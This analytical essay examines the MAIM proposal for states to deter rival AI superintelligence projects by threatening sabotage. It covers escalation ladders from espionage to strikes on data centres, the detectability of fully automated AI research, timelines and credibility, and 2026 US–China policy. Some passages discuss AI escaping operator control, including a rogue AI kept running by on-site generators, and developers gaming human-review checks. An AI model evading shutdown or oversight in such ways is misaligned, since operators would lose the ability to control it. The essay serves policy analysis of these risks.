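If a state cannot rely on fear to make its rival stop an AI project, it could try to stop the project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this if a project threatens their survival, and they want governments to use that prospect as a deterrent. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state stands ready to sabotage any bid by the other for AI dominance, so that neither makes one. Their main example of such a bid is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all AI research.

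### Why states would sabotage a rival

A bid for superintelligence threatens rival states whether the developers keep control of the AI or lose it. China would therefore have reason to stop an American project without first working out which outcome was more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The first step is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. Next is covert sabotage, with hackers or insiders spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. They want each side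 to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Tan calculates how large a prize would tempt a state to strike first:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the strike itself. If D is 1,000 and I is negligible, a state with a 90% chance of success needs a prize of only 111, but one with a 10% chance needs 9,000. Tan argues that an AI race has no such brake, because a state that won it would be too dominant for anyone to retaliate. MAIM therefore has to work before the project succeeds, which makes the choice of trigger much more important than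 it is for nuclear weapons.

Fully automated AI research is an attractive trigger for deterrence because it could lead both to dominance and to losing control of AI. It could also make a small lead decisive. If research becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Without such an acceleration, a rival six months behind has much less reason to attack.

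Precedents for this kind of sabotage are not very close. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go ahead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Neither China nor Iran had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States and China both have them now.

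### What a trigger needs

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where the line is. The other four concern the threat. The threatening state must be able to carry it out, it must be believable, it must be severe enough to outweigh what the other state would gain by crossing the line, and the government it targets must respond to consequences.

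An act in AI development can serve as a trigger for deterrence only if the rival state can see it, tell it apart from ordinary work and find out early enough to respond. Both states must also agree that the act is dangerous.

Fully automated AI research is hard to detect. A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next AI. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are also unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American competitors. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, some of which might spread false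 information about their progress.

Spies could still learn a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most AI companies, a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would let spies monitor a project. That was a reasonable description of security in 2025, but a government that feared sabotage would try to improve it. Arnold also points out that an agent who steals evidence of fully automated AI research may also obtain what is needed to start it.

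Inspections would be better than spying, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could partly avoid this problem by using imperfect spying to back a weak threat, which might persuade its rival to accept limited inspections and so make later threats more precise. But the state would have to rely on the weak threat first, when mistakes are most likely.

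An example shows how likely mistaken attacks might be. Suppose that ignoring a real recursion would do a state 40 units of harm, and that retaliation for sabotage would do it 10. If sabotage always worked, the state should attack once it thought the chance of a recursion was above 25%. At that level of suspicion, three out of four attacks would hit ordinary work. Arnold describes such a mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is close to superintelligence. A state that expected to be attacked by mistake might attack first.

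Recursion is also hard to tell apart from ordinary AI work, even though its definition is fairly clear. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else. AI can take over research gradually, without any single step looking like an act of aggression. Abecassis adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that.

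Some AI researchers see the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants divided on whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people fear. A rule against AI improving its own code, for example, might forbid harmless changes that make programs run faster.

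### How long a rival would have

Abecassis calls a recursion "as late in the game as one could possibly react", and he thinks it might move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that research could be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, which fits that reply, though their estimate is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

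A rival has less time than that, because it can act only after it detects the recursion. Suppose a recursion would take 12 months to produce a superintelligence. If spies need four months to detect it and leaders need two to decide how to respond, six months remain. A government that gave covert sabotage two months to work, and then open cyberattacks another two, would have two months left in which to use missiles. If the recursion took only six months, the leaders would decide on the day it finished.

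The threatened government might also need time to comply. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that if an AI escaped its operator's control in the United States, officials could not lawfully cut off its electricity quickly. They would probably have to go through the courts, and on-site generators could keep a data centre running even after the power was cut. A president who wanted to comply with a Chinese ultimatum could presumably pressure the company, but if it refused, Beijing might mistake the legal delay for defiance.

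### Whether both sides see the danger

Deterrence requires the other side to know what it must not do and why. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to hear about it or understand it. Wildeford and Delaney say that most people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Those attitudes would have to change a great deal for MAIM to work.

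Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change as officials grasp the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Chinese statements have already shifted somewhat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one China specialist considers this the strongest such language yet in so authoritative a publication, though the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

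AI companies, however, openly discuss recursion as a goal. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. A government can't easily treat recursion as close to an act of war while its own companies announce that they intend to pursue it.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

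Even a perfect trigger would be useless if the threat behind it were weak. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that the threat might be weak. They reason that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or carries on until a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, holding back is worth 0, and getting caught and stopped costs an extra k. The state holds back only if its chance of getting caught and stopped is above

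100 / (100 + k).

If k is 0, only certainty will deter the state. If k is 25, the chance must exceed 80%, and if k is 100, it must exceed 50%. A state that also feared losing control would be easier to deter.

The objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr is strongest if the threat covers all advanced AI. It is weaker if the threat covers only fully automated AI research, because a state could comply and keep its other AI work, but might lose the data centres that work depends on if it defied the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that tying sabotage to especially risky methods would push developers towards safer ones.

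The chance of stopping a project may be too low for deterrence, though. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, a year's work would take about 13 and a half months. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but this only slowed them down. He concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which would be much more likely to start a war.

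The state making the threat also has to survive carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking a nuclear response.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also call the threat "unilateral and coercive", and they worry that states would attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They say a race to superintelligence would carry the same risk of escalation even without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least make the risk more predictable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an uncontrolled race also raises this risk. But the claim of self-defence assumes the state threatened with sabotage is seeking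 dominance. If a private company automates its research to save money, its government may have no such plan, and sabotage would then look like an unprovoked attack.

### Vague lines and earlier lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

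The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would know if the grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With recursion, it would also be unclear whether the act had happened. A vague threat can discourage an obvious act, but it may not work against a gradual one, because a government may not realise that its own companies have drifted into it.

Abecassis would set an earlier trigger based on things outsiders can count, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier triggers and expect inspections to make them enforceable. The table compares some possible triggers.

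| Trigger | Can a rival see it? | Is it distinct from ordinary work? | Time left to respond | Do states agree it is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large concentration of chips | Mostly | No | Probably years | No |
| AI does most of a laboratory's research | With spies or inspectors | Barely | Probably months to years | No |
| AI does all of it | With spies or inspectors | On paper | Disputed, from weeks to years | Partly |
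| Progress becomes many times faster | Perhaps, from new products | Yes | Least | More likely |

A large concentration of chips is the easiest trigger to see, but it is also the furthest from the danger, and banning such concentrations would prevent a great deal of useful AI. Abecassis accepts this loss because he wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep most of AI's benefits, so they need a later trigger and much better intelligence on rivals' AI projects.

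### Three hard cases

By Anthropic's own rating, AI already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. That falls short of a recursion, and sabotage in response would be indefensible. But it is hard to say what would change at 50% or 90%. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, as in the earlier example, a developer could leave 1% of the work to people, stay short of full automation and still get half the speed of a full recursion.

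A second laboratory might have people approve every step without understanding it. If one engineer approves 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets about 29 seconds. The research is technically not fully autonomous, but the engineer adds almost nothing to its safety. A better definition would depend on whether the research would go differently if the people left. Inspectors could check how often reviewers reject changes and how long they spend on each, though a developer could reject a few at random to look careful.

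Another laboratory might use AI to do all its research and still progress slowly, perhaps because it had too few chips to run the experiments. It would have crossed the rival's red line without getting any closer to dominance. An attack would risk war for little gain, but doing nothing would make the rival's next threat less believable. The rival also could not be sure that progress would stay slow, so demanding an inspection would be more sensible than sabotage.

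Full autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A trigger that combined the pace of progress with the quality of human review would handle these cases better, but it would be harder to explain in a public warning and harder for a foreign government to check.

### If control weakens gradually

MAIM is much less useful if people lose control gradually. Suppose each further year of a rival's AI progress adds 3 points of expected harm, and sabotage causes 10 points of harm through retaliation. An attack would be worthwhile only if it delayed the rival by more than 3.3 years. A one-year delay would never justify an attack, even though ten years of waiting add 30 points of harm. If the harm from sabotage also rises by 2 points a year, as hospitals and banks come to rely on the same data centres, an attack five years later would have to delay the rival by 6.7 years. The best time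 to attack would therefore be at the start, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Sabotage is an even worse response when control erodes through dependence on AI. If a country can no longer manage without AI, destroying its data centres would cause the collapse that its officials fear if they switch the AI off. It also would not reduce the attacker's own dependence.

Some parts of MAIM would still be useful. Inspections and regular talks could help states judge how fast risk was rising, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that two governments could use together. Two of MAIM's RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that do not need a trigger. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026)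 aims to discourage conflict by making the United States better able to withstand it. Resilience is useful whether danger comes suddenly or slowly, but it gives little protection against an AI that could defeat every state.

Governments could also respond more mildly to the same trigger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that the United States set thresholds for automated AI research and, if a company crosses one, give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A false alarm would then do much less harm. If the response did 1 unit of harm instead of the 10 in the earlier example, and worked as well, a government could act at an estimated 2.5% chance of a recursion instead of 25%. This policy would not restrain a foreign rival unless the rival adopted similar rules.

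### When everything below the line looks safe

A red line at full automation can also make people careless about research that falls short of it. If rivals would sabotage only fully automated research, a developer that automates 95% of its research can claim to have stayed within the rules. Its government might defend the work as permitted, even if nobody had shown that it was safe.

How much this matters depends on how the risk grows. The two logistic curves used earlier are both centred on level 50. If states draw the line at level 45, a project just below it has a 0.7% risk of losing control on the steep curve and a 38% risk on the gentle one. The line would therefore prevent nearly all of the danger on the steep curve, but on the gentle curve, projects that stay below it would still carry much of the danger.

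The Hugging Face attack was a serious failure well below the line. Such failures are the best argument for the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, because a developer that does not know exactly where the line is cannot safely go right up to it. But ambiguity also makes it easier for a state to cross the line by accident. Several lines with different consequences would reduce both problems. For example, there could be compulsory reports at one level, inspections at a higher one, and a threat of sabotage only at the top.

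### What governments had done by November 2026

No government appears to have publicly declared that it would respond to fully automated AI research with sabotage. Proposals for managing such research have come from outside government. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. IFP recommended that the United States and China draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, urged Trump and Xi before the September summit to set hard red lines on AI that improves itself.

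Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a laboratory from automating its research. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" that would "control and stifle" superintelligence.

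Three days later Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. He called on AI researchers to leave the "default path".

The US and Chinese governments are closer to agreeing on when to warn each other. They plan to share warnings of dangerous AI incidents, but in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says they would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents and then agree on how serious one must be to warrant a warning. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. That would be much easier to recognise than fully automated AI research, but the warning would come only after an AI was out of control.
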